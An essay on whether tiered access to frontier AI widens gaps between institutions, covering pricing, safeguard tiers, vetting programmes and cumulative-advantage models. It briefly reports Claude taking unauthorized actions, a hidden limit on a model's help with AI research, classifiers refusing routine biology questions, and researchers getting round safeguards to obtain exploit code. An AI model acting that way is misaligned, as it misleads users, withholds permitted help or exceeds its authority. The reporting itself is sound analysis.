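# Whether tiered access to frontier AI compounds inequality between institutions

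## What it would mean for unequal access to compound

Under tiered access to frontier AI, users get different models, safeguards, amounts of use or release dates depending on what they pay, how a supplier has vetted them or which organisation they belong to. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability at the time. Many users are institutions such as hospitals, universities, firms and public agencies, which acquire technology to serve others or to compete. In April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, and offered it only to selected organisations. Tanabe (2026), in *Why Is Cutting-Edge AI Not Made Available to the General Public?*, took the decision as a sign that the supply of AI may split into two tiers.

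It is harder to show that unequal access compounds than to show that it exists. Access compounds when having a lead raises the leader's later rate of gain relative to the follower's, so that the relative gap grows. Sociologists and economists study this process as cumulative advantage, or the Matthew effect. A hospital that gets a diagnostic model a year before its neighbour has a lead, but the lead compounds only if that year makes the hospital improve faster than its neighbour afterwards.

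Three gaps can open between the two hospitals, and they often don't change together. The access gap is the difference in which technologies, and which versions of them, institutions can obtain. The use gap is the difference in how widely and how well they use them. The outcome gap is the difference in results such as patient survival, research output, revenue or security. A small hospital may hold the same licence as a teaching hospital but leave the software idle because it lacks complements, the things a technology needs to be useful, such as trained staff, clean data or redesigned procedures. Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026) reports a similar point about companies from economists advising Kevin Warsh, the chairman of the US Federal Reserve. They held that firms themselves determine how fast AI spreads, and that its use is "wide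 but shallow".

Popular estimates tend to combine gaps in access with gaps in use. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who joined Anthropic in 2026, estimated that about 5,000 people have access to the strongest internal systems, as 爱范儿 reported in *全球只有5000人能用上最强AI，卡帕西：80亿人正被加速甩开* (2026). He also estimated that some 20 million people use frontier models intensively, one to two billion occasionally use free products, and six billion have hardly encountered a language model. The difference between the 20 million and the 5,000 is an access gap, because companies keep the strongest systems in-house. Much of the difference between occasional and intensive users is a use gap. Because these estimates count individuals, they are of little help in comparing hospitals or universities.

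### The claim that a lead feeds itself

In its strongest form, the claim has four steps. Early access lets an institution do more work. That work yields money, data and know-how that a latecomer cannot simply buy. The institution puts these toward the next model and toward using it better. Meanwhile, scarcity and vetting delay the latecomer's access, so the leader already has a newer model by the time the latecomer gets the old one.

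Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, give the claim a careful academic form. They write about AI agents, systems that carry out multistep tasks with considerable autonomy, and define agentic inequality as the disparities in power and outcomes that may follow from unequal access to agents and from differences in their quality and number. Their framework has three dimensions:

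- **Availability** depends partly on whether a company sells the agent to a given user, the law permits it and the user has the infrastructure to run it. It also depends on whether the user can work with the agent, given its price, language and difficulty. Access to a model is not yet access to a working agent, because the surrounding software is complex and only a few providers supply it.
- **Quality** covers core intelligence, speed, reliability, the ability to use outside tools, and disposition, such as aggressiveness in a negotiation. A hospital's agent may reason well and still be of little use if it cannot open the patient records.
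- **Quantity** is the number of agents an institution can run. Many agents can try different routes to a solution at once, and several modest ones sometimes outperform a single better one, although the returns can fall sharply when the agents are near copies of each other.

Sharp and colleagues think agents differ from earlier technologies because running many of them resembles directing a workforce, and because one user's agents may bargain or compete directly with another's. They describe two ways large firms could extend their lead. A dominant firm could use its own data to build better agents, improve its service with them, attract more users and so collect more data. It could also run more agents than its rivals, and so automate and innovate on a scale they cannot match. They treat both as possibilities and also describe the reverse, in which cheap agents let a start-up do work that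 once needed a large staff.

Writing about the restricted models in Asia Times, Nilesh Jasani, founder of the Singapore company GenInnov, described a "permanent structural moat" around firms with large AI budgets, whose institutional intelligence "compounds daily". Jasani put the cost of a serious agent-based programming setup at $4,000 per developer per month, which a large company can easily afford but which threatens a young company's survival. The large company can also afford a hundred failed experiments before it finds what works. This account of how spending turns into know-how is plausible, but Jasani gives no source for the $4,000 figure and no measurements of a widening gap between firms.

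Leicht's *Cut Off* focuses on why latecomers would keep waiting. Suppliers fear misuse and distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a stronger model's output. Serving each additional customer also takes scarce computing power, which copying ordinary software does not. Once the US government oversees releases, it may use that control for its own strategic ends. Leicht expects these pressures to reinforce each other. Greater efficiency helps latecomers only to a limited extent, because it makes last year's capability cheap while the newest capability keeps getting more expensive.

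The most direct accusation that unequal access compounds concerned the terms of a public model. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a hidden limit on requests for help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's justification that recent models can accelerate their own development. Jeremy Howard, head of the non-profit research group Fast AI, replied that Anthropic would use its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried, so that "the AI frontier advances, & power imbalance increases". *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic apologised a day after the release and said it would make the limit visible. That answers the charge of deception but not Howard's argument.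 However, his argument concerns AI developers, and few hospitals or public agencies train frontier models.

Other critics are concerned about institutions outside the top tier. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, wants university researchers to be able to reach the frontier without joining one of a handful of companies. American Banker's *The banking industry is not ready for a world of AI-boosted hackers* objects that the roughly 50 organisations with early access to Mythos do not represent the financial system, which includes community banks. A Singaporean minister told parliament in May 2026 that the government had no direct access to Mythos, ORF Middle East reported. The Digital Rights Foundation's *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026) raises the same worry about access for researchers outside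 Western institutions to GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model that OpenAI offers to "trusted" users. These sources identify gaps in access, but none gives evidence that the top tier's lead makes the gaps grow.

### The case for rapid spread

Opponents of the claim hold that AI spreads quickly and helps the weakest users most. Their commercial argument starts from the cost of training. Willison (2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology, as saying that a developer recovers much of a frontier model's cost in the few months when the model is broadly available and still ahead of its competitors. Every week of delay reduces that income. In a speech covered by Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said that competition could turn AI into "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity" that helps small businesses, or market power could concentrate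 in a few winning companies. He said competition had so far kept access relatively broad, according to IANS's *US* (2026).

The idea that AI helps the weakest most comes largely from studies of workers. Sharp and colleagues cite several in which AI tools raised the productivity of less experienced staff, but they doubt that the effect would last if agents that run whole workflows replaced tools that assist people. Colleagues in one firm also share its software, data and training, so a smaller gap between them does not show whether the gap between a well-equipped firm and a poor one would shrink. The rapid growth of ChatGPT in low- and middle-income countries, which Sharp and colleagues attribute to an interface that requires only ordinary language, is more relevant. But it is evidence of use by individuals, and does not show whether poorer institutions are catching up.

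Frazier (2026), in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, gives an example from law that supports both sides of the question. In a Stanford study, law professors preferred AI answers to complex legal questions over their colleagues' answers 75 percent of the time. A tenant without a lawyer would gain more from such a system than a landlord who already has a lawyer. Frazier fears that the tenant will not get access, because the largest companies get tokens first. Tokens are the snippets of text by which suppliers meter AI use. Frazier also predicts better health for patients whose doctors use the latest AI, but supports this with a survey of how many doctors use AI, which does not measure patients' health.

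Electricity eventually reached nearly everyone, but the market was slow to deliver it. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* reports that by 1930 nearly 90% of urban American homes had power, compared with roughly 10% of farms. Wiring the countryside took years of federal loans. In *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'*, Wheeler likewise doubts that falling prices alone will close the gap in AI.

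Much of the disagreement is about whether an institution needs the best model or a good-enough one. Leicht assumes it needs the best, because rivals and attackers will have it. Sharp and colleagues allow that a good-enough tier may serve for most routine work. Both can be right, for different institutions. If a cheap model reads a patient's scan correctly, the patient is no worse off because a hospital across the country has a better one, but a bank loses a great deal when criminals attack it with stronger software than its own.

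### Four ways a gap can move

Suppose two hospitals use AI to help with difficult cases. In year 0, Hospital A completes 20 such cases a week and Hospital B completes 10. The table gives four invented futures. The absolute gap is A's figure minus B's, and the relative gap is A's divided by B's. The lag is the time between the leader reaching a level and the follower reaching it.

| Pattern | Hospital A, years 0–3 | Hospital B, years 0–3 | Absolute gap, year 0 to year 3 | Relative gap, year 0 to year 3 | Lag behind A's level in year 0 and in year 3 |
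|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compounding | 20, 60, 180, 540 | 10, 20, 40, 80 | 10 to 460 | 2 to 6.75 | 1 year, then about 2.75 years |
| Constant ratio | 20, 40, 80, 160 | 10, 20, 40, 80 | 10 to 80 | 2 to 2 | 1 year, then 1 year |
| Constant lag | 20, 30, 40, 50 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 10 to 10 | 2 to 1.25 | 1 year, then 1 year |
| Convergence | 20, 30, 36, 40 | 10, 24, 34, 40 | 10 to 0 | 2 to 1 | about 0.7 years, then none |

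(Lags that run past year 3 assume that Hospital B keeps growing at the same pace.)

In the compounding case, A triples its cases every year while B only doubles them, because A's staff learn from their larger caseload and improve the system. If B had received the system first, B would have tripled its cases and A would have doubled them. A relative gap that grows for some other reason would not reverse in this way. The figures in the table are not enough to establish which kind of gap it is, because they don't include what would have happened if B had gone first.

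In the constant-ratio case, both hospitals double their cases every year, and B is always exactly one year behind. The absolute gap grows eightfold in three years, while the relative gap stays the same. A campaigner who calls the gap widening and a supplier who calls it stable would both be right. If both hospitals instead add ten cases a year, B is still one year behind, but the absolute gap stays the same and the relative gap shrinks.

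Leicht's prediction about releases fits a constant lag better than compounding. Leicht expects each new model to go first to security agencies, then to trusted firms, and then, a few months after development, to everyone else in a limited form. Practically unlimited access would come only once the next model had started through the same sequence. Latecomers would always be behind, but they would fall further behind only if the leaders built up a lasting advantage during those months, which Jasani asserts they do.

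Adoption figures can mislead in another way, because a share cannot exceed 100%. Suppose the share of large hospitals with a certain machine is 10%, 50%, 90% and 98% in four successive surveys, and small hospitals trail by one survey, at 2%, 10%, 50% and 90%. The gap is then 8, 40, 40 and 8 percentage points. A study that stopped at the second survey would report that the gap had grown fivefold, even though small hospitals stayed one survey behind throughout.

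Results such as deaths have the same ambiguity. If mortality after an operation falls from 10% to 2% at a large hospital and from 12% to 3% at a small one, the difference shrinks from two points to one, but the ratio of the small hospital's death rate to the large one's rises from 1.2 to 1.5. The gap therefore widens when measured by that ratio, even though it narrows when measured by survival rates. The difference in points matters most to a patient choosing where to go, since it gives the extra deaths per hundred operations. Researchers testing for compounding have to choose their measure before they see the results.

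### What would confirm compounding

To show that unequal access compounds, researchers would need to find that the relative gap between institutions grows over several periods and that the lead in access came before the faster growth. A one-time benefit is not enough, because a hospital may jump ahead when it installs a model and then improve at the same rate as everyone else. The most informative evidence comes after the follower obtains the same model. If the leader's advantage came only from having the model, the two growth rates should then converge. If the leader keeps pulling away, the cause may be something it accumulated earlier, such as data, trained staff or reputation. Researchers would then need to trace that asset and show that institutions with longer leads have more of it.

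Even this pattern could have another cause, most importantly wealth. A rich hospital can buy AI early, but it can also hire more nurses, replace old equipment and attract healthier patients, all of which improve its results without any AI. Suppose the number of patients treated successfully each year was already growing by 4% a year at Hospital A and 1% at Hospital B, and that both rates continue after A gets a frontier model in 2026 that has no effect. Ten years later, the ratio of A's successes to B's will have grown by about a third. A study that began in 2026 would find early access followed by a widening relative gap, the same pattern that compounding would produce.

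The danger is real because suppliers and markets do not hand out access at random. By Jasani's own account, the organisations that secured computing power earliest were those with the money to pay for it, and according to Frazier the largest companies get access first. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing how fast institutions were improving before they got the technology. Better still, they can look for similar institutions that got it at different times for reasons unrelated to their prospects, such as a lottery, an eligibility cut-off or a supplier's regional timetable.

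They also have to measure wealth before the technology arrives. If AI raises a hospital's income and the hospital spends that income on better AI, its later wealth is part of the compounding, and statistically adjusting for it would remove the effect under study. Spillovers, which are benefits or harms that reach institutions that did not acquire the technology, also complicate the comparison. When a large bank uses a restricted model to find a flaw in common software and the maker repairs it, a small bank that uses the same software becomes safer too.

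Medicine is a useful place to look for such evidence. Records often show when a hospital bought an expensive machine, and researchers can compare deaths, complications and transfers across hospitals, adjusting for patients' age and illness. Scanners and surgical robots have been in use long enough for researchers to see whether late adopters caught up. Researchers can use this history to test whether money, skill and reputation reinforce an early lead, but not to test Howard's argument about AI that speeds up AI research, because a scanner does not help to design its successor.

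## How access to frontier AI is divided, and how long each restriction lasts

As of December 2026, suppliers and the US government restrict frontier AI by delaying access to models and by blocking some of what the models can do. These restrictions depend on what users pay, who they are and how close they are to the supplier. A hospital that gets a model two months late can still end up with the same model as everyone else, but it may wait indefinitely for capabilities its supplier blocks.

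### Price and usage limits

Organisations that build on suppliers' models usually pay by the token. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, costs $8 per million input tokens (the text a user sends) and $40 per million output tokens (the text the model produces). According to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), these rates are 20% below those of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and twice those of Anthropic's own Opus 5.5. Anthropic also sells a fast mode, which generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price, $16 and $80 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fast mode uses the same model but lets the buyer get through more work in a day.

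A model's price per token is a poor guide to what a task will cost. Franzen cites results from FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether an AI-written change is good enough to merge into a real software project. Fable 5.2 cost $6.72 per task on average at high effort. Opus 5.5 reached a nearly identical score at its maximum setting but cost $12.82 per task, even though its tokens are half the price. An institution that chooses the model with cheaper tokens can therefore end up paying more for difficult work. Spending more on the same model doesn't always improve results either, since Fable at maximum effort cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than it did at a cheaper setting.

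Subscriptions also limit how much customers can use a model. When Fable 5 came back on sale in July 2026 after a brief withdrawal, subscribers to several plans could, for one week, spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). After that they had to buy usage credits to use it. A small clinic on such a plan could still use the model, but no longer for a flat fee.

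### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic sells its strongest public model under two names, Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, at the same price per token but with different safeguards. Any customer can buy Fable, which has strong restrictions on cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser restrictions, and organisations have to apply for it through one of two verification programmes, for cybersecurity or the life sciences.

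Much of the difference comes from classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that it is harder to slip a dangerous one through. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered the blocked requests instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) put the share of sessions affected at less than 5% on average.

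The burden on medicine may be much heavier than that average suggests. Silicon Canals reported that the biology classifiers were sending routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines, prions and cancer to the weaker model. A cancer centre could have run into the filter all day, while a law firm would seldom have noticed it. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* notes that Fable 5 also came with compulsory data retention. This is awkward for a hospital that handles patient records. In September, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presented the next version as a response to customers' complaints about price, data retention and safeguards.

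The filters are much stricter in cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work". Since 6 October 2026, security professionals have been able to apply for three levels of looser safeguards, all of which include Mythos. *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, describes the terms. Defense Access covers monitoring, responding to break-ins and analysing malicious software. Red Team Access adds penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), and Specialized Access is the highest level. Each higher level blocks less and requires stricter identity and security checks.

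Eligibility depends partly on the customer's plan. Anthropic lets organisations that use its Enterprise plan or its programming interface (API) apply for any level. Team and personal subscribers can apply only for Defense Access, which is also open to independent researchers. All participants must accept data retention. Those with Defense Access also have until 15 December 2026 to adopt phishing-resistant logins and stop using API keys, which programs use as passwords to identify themselves to other programs. A small hospital with two IT staff is therefore eligible to apply, but much of the work of applying and changing the login system is the same for a hospital of any size, so it takes up a larger share of a small department's time.

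OpenAI likewise vets the users of GPT-Rosalind.

### Early access for partners

Suppliers also give chosen organisations a model before others can buy it. OpenAI and Anthropic have released models to select partners first, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations in early April 2026 so they could look for flaws in important software. It later invited about 150 more, in over 15 countries, provided each met its security requirements. In October it merged Glasswing into the cyber verification programme.

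OpenAI's counterpart is Daybreak. Google gave selected cybersecurity defenders access to Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026 through its Fairwind programme. Franzen reports that Carbon was still in limited release on 9 November and that most developers had to use Gemini 4 Argon instead. Defenders of software that many institutions share have a strong case for getting access first, because their repairs protect others too, but a hospital that only uses such software is unlikely to become a partner.

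By the summer, suppliers may no longer have had the final say over their own lists. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relays a July CNBC report, based on two people familiar with the matter, that the Trump administration was dictating which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The partner lists of Glasswing and Daybreak now needed government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House replied that participation was "voluntary". Both accounts could be accurate, since a company that had just lost its newest model to a government order would have good reason to go along with a voluntary process.

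Institutions outside these lists may find it hard to learn how to join. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports confusion about a "trusted partner" programme that gives companies the most advanced models before the public gets them. Companies with staff in Washington are better placed than county hospitals to find out the rules.

The government also has privileged access. After the June withdrawal, Anthropic promised designated agencies expanded early access to any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, so they can test it before broad release.

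### Nationality and export rules

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, the US government applied export controls to both. Anthropic had to shut out foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, but it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports frustration among cybersecurity and technology customers, at a time when Anthropic had been planning to give more businesses access.

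The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after less than three weeks. Users got Fable 5 back the next day, but the new classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding, a small restriction that has no end date.

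Nationality also affected who regained access first. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June, but at the end of the month Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other domestic and foreign partners. Because the order applied to individuals, it would also have been awkward for institutions. If it had lasted, an American hospital would have needed a way to keep doctors who were foreign nationals off a system that their colleagues used.

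US public bodies can face a separate wait because of their own security rules. Until 30 November 2026, no version of Mythos was available in AWS GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud for sensitive government work. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026) announced that vetted security teams could use Mythos 5.2 there, including for work under US arms-export rules. An agency that could work only in GovCloud got its first Mythos model almost eight months after the first Glasswing partners did.

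### Models kept inside the laboratory

The most restricted models are those that only a company's own staff use. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed one that it called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company was using it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and had no plans to release it. Model 2 was a smaller advance than Mythos had been over its predecessor, so outsiders were missing less than in the spring.

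Safety measures can widen or narrow the gap in access between an AI company's staff and its customers. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the existing classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Models already on sale, such as Fable 5.2, remained available. Anthropic has not announced an end date for the pause, and while it lasts, only staff and the outsiders the company admits can use any new model it finishes.

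Anthropic also placed a restriction on itself instead of outside institutions, limiting its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. It delayed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei considered six weeks a long time because the leading US companies usually trail one another by a few months at most. By that standard, a hospital that waits two months for a model falls behind by about as much as one leading laboratory trails another. This comparison does not account for how much laboratories gain from using their own models in research.

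### How long the waits have been

The restrictions of 2026 lasted from under three weeks to more than half a year, and some have not ended.

| What users were waiting for | Restricted stage | Wider stage | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| General abilities of a Mythos-class model | About 50 partners, early April | Anyone who pays for Fable 5, 9 June | About 2 months |
| Return of Fable 5 | Withdrawn from everyone, 12 June | Back on sale, 1 July | 19 days |
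| Mythos with looser cyber safeguards | About 50 partners, early April | Individual defenders can apply, 6 October | About 6 months, and vetting remains |
| Mythos in AWS GovCloud | Other customers, early April | Vetted US public bodies, 30 November | Almost 8 months, and vetting remains |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Selected defenders, 28 October | Still limited on 9 November | At least 12 days |
| Model 2 | Anthropic staff, by August | No release planned as of August | Open-ended |
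| Anthropic's new frontier models | General release paused by late November | No date given | Open-ended |

Most of these cases come from one company in one year, so they are weak evidence of how long the next wait will be, but they do show that the kind of restriction changed. Anthropic held back the whole of Mythos Preview in April. From June onwards it released each Fable and its matching Mythos together, and gave customers different safeguards instead of different release dates. Fortune (2026) quotes an Anthropic executive explaining that the company released the June models because it felt "more confident with our safety guardrails in place". Better filters had shortened the wait for most abilities but blocked some of them. With the pause in November, the company began holding back whole models again.

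OpenAI's Astra also reached customers after a delay. According to Axios, OpenAI was slowing the release in August because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. By 9 November the company was publishing standard prices for Astra, so customers waited less than three more months.

### Functions that waiting does not unlock

A supplier that releases every model to small hospitals two months late keeps them two months behind, but withholding a function lets the lag grow. If the supplier blocks vulnerability research on every public model, a hospital without verification makes no progress on that function by buying new versions. It falls further behind verified institutions each time the version available to them improves.

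Institutions can end that wait by passing verification, so a function is permanently withheld only from those that never apply or cannot pass. Anthropic widened verification in stages. In August 2026, its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that the model was available in Claude Security, one of its products, and set out plans for the programme that opened in October.

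Researchers have also proposed tiered systems in which public bodies would set the rules. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) describes three tiers. The first, for learning, gives everyone access to deliberately limited models, even anonymously. The second, for research, development and business, requires registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises. The third opens the most capable systems only to vetted organisations and keeps a full record of their use.

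A system's tier depends on its capability, its autonomy, its field of use, and its declared purpose and safety record, and the system is assigned the highest tier that any of these indicates. A modest model could therefore be placed in the top tier if it ran for long periods with authority to act on other systems, as a hospital's scheduling agent might. Toh and Jain prefer to have an independent body define the tiers, because developers who classify their own systems face no outside check and regulators' thresholds are slow and coarse.

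Anthropic sells one highly capable model to the public with some functions blocked, whereas MAIAM would put a frontier model in the top tier, so a small hospital would have to pass vetting even to use it for paperwork. Without vetting, the hospital's wait would depend on how the body defines that tier. If the top tier means "at or near the frontier", today's best model leaves it once better ones appear, and the restriction is a delay. If it means a fixed level of dangerous capability, the model stays there permanently. Toh and Jain use both descriptions, but want the boundary to depend mainly on tests of dangerous capability.

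### Catching up through open-weight models and lower prices

Institutions that a supplier turns away can wait for someone else to match its model. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, and the developer cannot take them back or check who uses them. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The estimate predates every model in the table above. It also covers only released models, so it understates how far open-weight models trail those that companies keep in-house.

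An average can hide large differences between tasks. When Anthropic investigated the Amazon report, it found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, a Chinese company known for open-weight models. Withdrawing Fable 5 therefore withheld very little for that task. Anthropic maintains that Mythos has much stronger abilities that the technique did not expose. If so, outsiders would have to wait longer for those.

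Open weights can undo a functional restriction as well as a delay, because users can remove the safeguards. Toh and Jain cite experiments in which researchers stripped a model's safety training for a few hundred dollars or less, and for this reason they oppose publishing the weights of frontier models. Tanabe forecasts that if models as capable as those at the frontier spread widely and controls weaken, the two tiers will disappear and AI will become broadly available in practice, to attackers as well as hospitals.

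Falling prices shorten the wait for institutions with tight budgets. In June 2026, Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Fable 5.1 kept those rates in September, but Anthropic estimated that typical workloads would cost 25% less. Fable 5.2 then cut the listed rates by 20% in November. If a typical job uses as many tokens on 5.2 as on 5.1, its cost fell by 40% in five months, or about 70% a year, while the model improved.

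The price of a fixed level of capability can fall much faster, because a buyer content with last year's level can switch to a smaller model. In March 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50-fold. A job that costs $100,000 today would cost about $30,000 in a year at the pace of Fable's price cuts, or $2,000 at Epoch's median rate. Epoch's rates describe models from before 2025 and may not have lasted. An institution that always needs the newest model gains much less, because it keeps paying frontier prices.

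### The same workload at two hospitals

Suppose a critical access hospital, a federally designated small rural hospital in the US, spends $25 million a year, and a large teaching hospital spends $2.5 billion. Each uses an AI agent for 20 software tasks a day, or 7,300 a year, such as repairing the links between laboratory systems and patient records. The budgets and workload are invented, but the costs per task are averages from FrontierCode 2.0, with the fast-mode cost calculated as double the standard cost.

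| Model and setting | Cost per task | Yearly cost | Share of small hospital's budget | Share of large hospital's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, high effort | $6.72 | $49,056 | 0.20% | 0.002% |
| Opus 5.5, maximum effort | $12.82 | $93,586 | 0.37% | 0.004% |
| Fable 5.2, high effort, fast mode | $13.44 | $98,112 | 0.39% | 0.004% |
| Fable 5.2, maximum effort | $44.70 | $326,310 | 1.31% | 0.013% |

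The small hospital spends a hundred times as large a share of its budget on the same work. That disadvantage disappears if a hospital's workload grows in proportion to its budget. A teaching hospital that needed 2,000 tasks a day would pay $4.9 million for Fable at high effort, which is also 0.20% of its budget. Price therefore disadvantages small institutions most in jobs that take about the same amount of work everywhere, such as securing a records system, and least in jobs that grow with the number of patients.

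Even for the small hospital, checking the agent's work may cost more than the tokens. If an employee spends 15 minutes on each result, checking takes 1,825 hours a year, close to a full-time job. At $60 an hour, that costs $109,500, more than twice the bill for Fable at high effort. If token prices fell a further 40%, the hospital would save about $20,000 a year but would still have to find and pay someone who can tell whether the work is right.

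## How an early lead can reinforce itself

A small hospital is behind a larger one if it waits two months longer for a model or spends a larger share of its budget on it. It falls further behind only if the larger hospital can use its lead to advance faster. Since the 1960s, researchers have studied how early leads grow, mostly among scientists, whose grants, prizes and citations are well recorded.

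In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the US sociologist Robert Merton drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. The laureates said famous scientists get too much credit for joint work and for discoveries that several people make independently, while unknown scientists get too little. Merton named the pattern after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. Recognition also brings better facilities, so undeserved credit one year can become a real difference in research capacity the next.

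Merton applied the idea to universities too. Centres with a record of excellence get far more research money, and their prestige attracts the most promising students, so the rich get richer "at a rate that makes the poor become relatively poorer". Six universities, including Harvard and Berkeley, produced 22% of doctorates in the physical and biological sciences but 69% of the PhDs who later won Nobel prizes. Reinforcement could explain these figures, but so could skill at choosing students. *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment* (Way, Morgan and colleagues, 2019) compared matched pairs of researchers across a whole field to separate the two explanations. It found that where researchers worked, not selection, drove their productivity and prominence. The same recruit therefore achieves more at a university with a stronger environment.

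The historian of science Derek de Solla Price expressed the idea mathematically in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976). In his model, a paper's chance of receiving the next citation is proportional to the number it already has plus one, which lets uncited papers get their first. A paper with nine citations is therefore ten times as likely to get the next one as a paper with none. Papers that fail to get a citation face no extra penalty. Most papers end up with few citations and a handful with very many, even if all of them are equally good.

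The economist W. Brian Arthur studied a similar process in markets for technology, where each adoption can make a technology cheaper or more useful to the next buyer. Suppose half the buyers prefer system A and half prefer system B, each by 10 points, and every earlier sale adds one point to a system's value. Buyers arrive in random order. While the two systems' sales stay close, everyone buys the one they prefer. Once A happens to lead by more than 10 sales, even buyers who prefer B choose A, and B never sells again. Arthur called this lock-in, and the system that wins may not be the better one. The model also fits rival institutions wherever people choose one because others have.

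### How strong the feedback has to be

A simple growth rule shows how much reinforcement it takes for a relative gap to grow:

dx/dt = r × x^β

Here x is what an institution has accumulated, such as research income or the number of cases it handles a year, and dx/dt is how fast x grows. The constant r sets the general pace, and β (beta) sets how strongly growth depends on what the institution already has. Dividing both sides by x gives the proportional growth rate, r × x^(β−1). When two institutions have the same r, the larger one grows faster in proportion to its size only if β is above 1.

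Suppose one institution starts at 110 and another at 100, and r is set so that the smaller one first gains 10 a year.

| β | Larger institution after 5 years | Smaller institution after 5 years | Absolute gap (10 at the start) | Ratio (1.10 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 150 | 10 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 181 | 165 | 16 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 244 | 200 | 44 | 1.22 |

With β at 0, both institutions gain 10 a year whatever their size, so the lead slowly shrinks relative to their size. With β at 1, they grow like two savings accounts with the same interest rate. The absolute gap grows, but the ratio stays the same. Ordinary compound interest is therefore not enough to make access compound in the sense that matters here, or to make the poor relatively poorer, as Merton put it. With β at 2, the ratio grows as well.

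A β of 2 can arise when two kinds of feedback multiply each other. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic tool improves in proportion to the number of cases it has been trained on, and the number of new cases depends on both the tool's quality and the size of the staff. If quality and staff each grow in proportion to x, new cases grow in proportion to x². If the tool improves less with each additional case, β falls towards 1. If the hospital's own cases make no difference because the supplier improves the tool for every customer at once, this source of compounding disappears.

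No institution can follow the rule with β at 2 for long. By year nine, the larger institution would be at 11,000 and the smaller at 1,000, and a few weeks later the larger one would be infinitely big. A real hospital would run out of patients, staff or room for improvement long before then, and the feedback would weaken. A gap that widens quickly for five years is therefore poor evidence of how it will change over the next twenty.

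The smaller institution's lag in time also stays constant. With β at 2, it reaches 110 after about 11 months, and it reaches the larger institution's year-five level of 244 about 11 months after year five. The lag can stay constant even while the ratio between the two grows faster and faster, provided the smaller institution can take the same path. The lag grows only if something slows the smaller institution, for instance if the larger one has hired the people the smaller one needs.

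### Chance and contested resources

The growth rule leaves out luck and competition between the two institutions. The Pólya urn model includes both. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. If each colour represents a university and each draw awards a grant, every grant a university wins improves its chance of winning the next.

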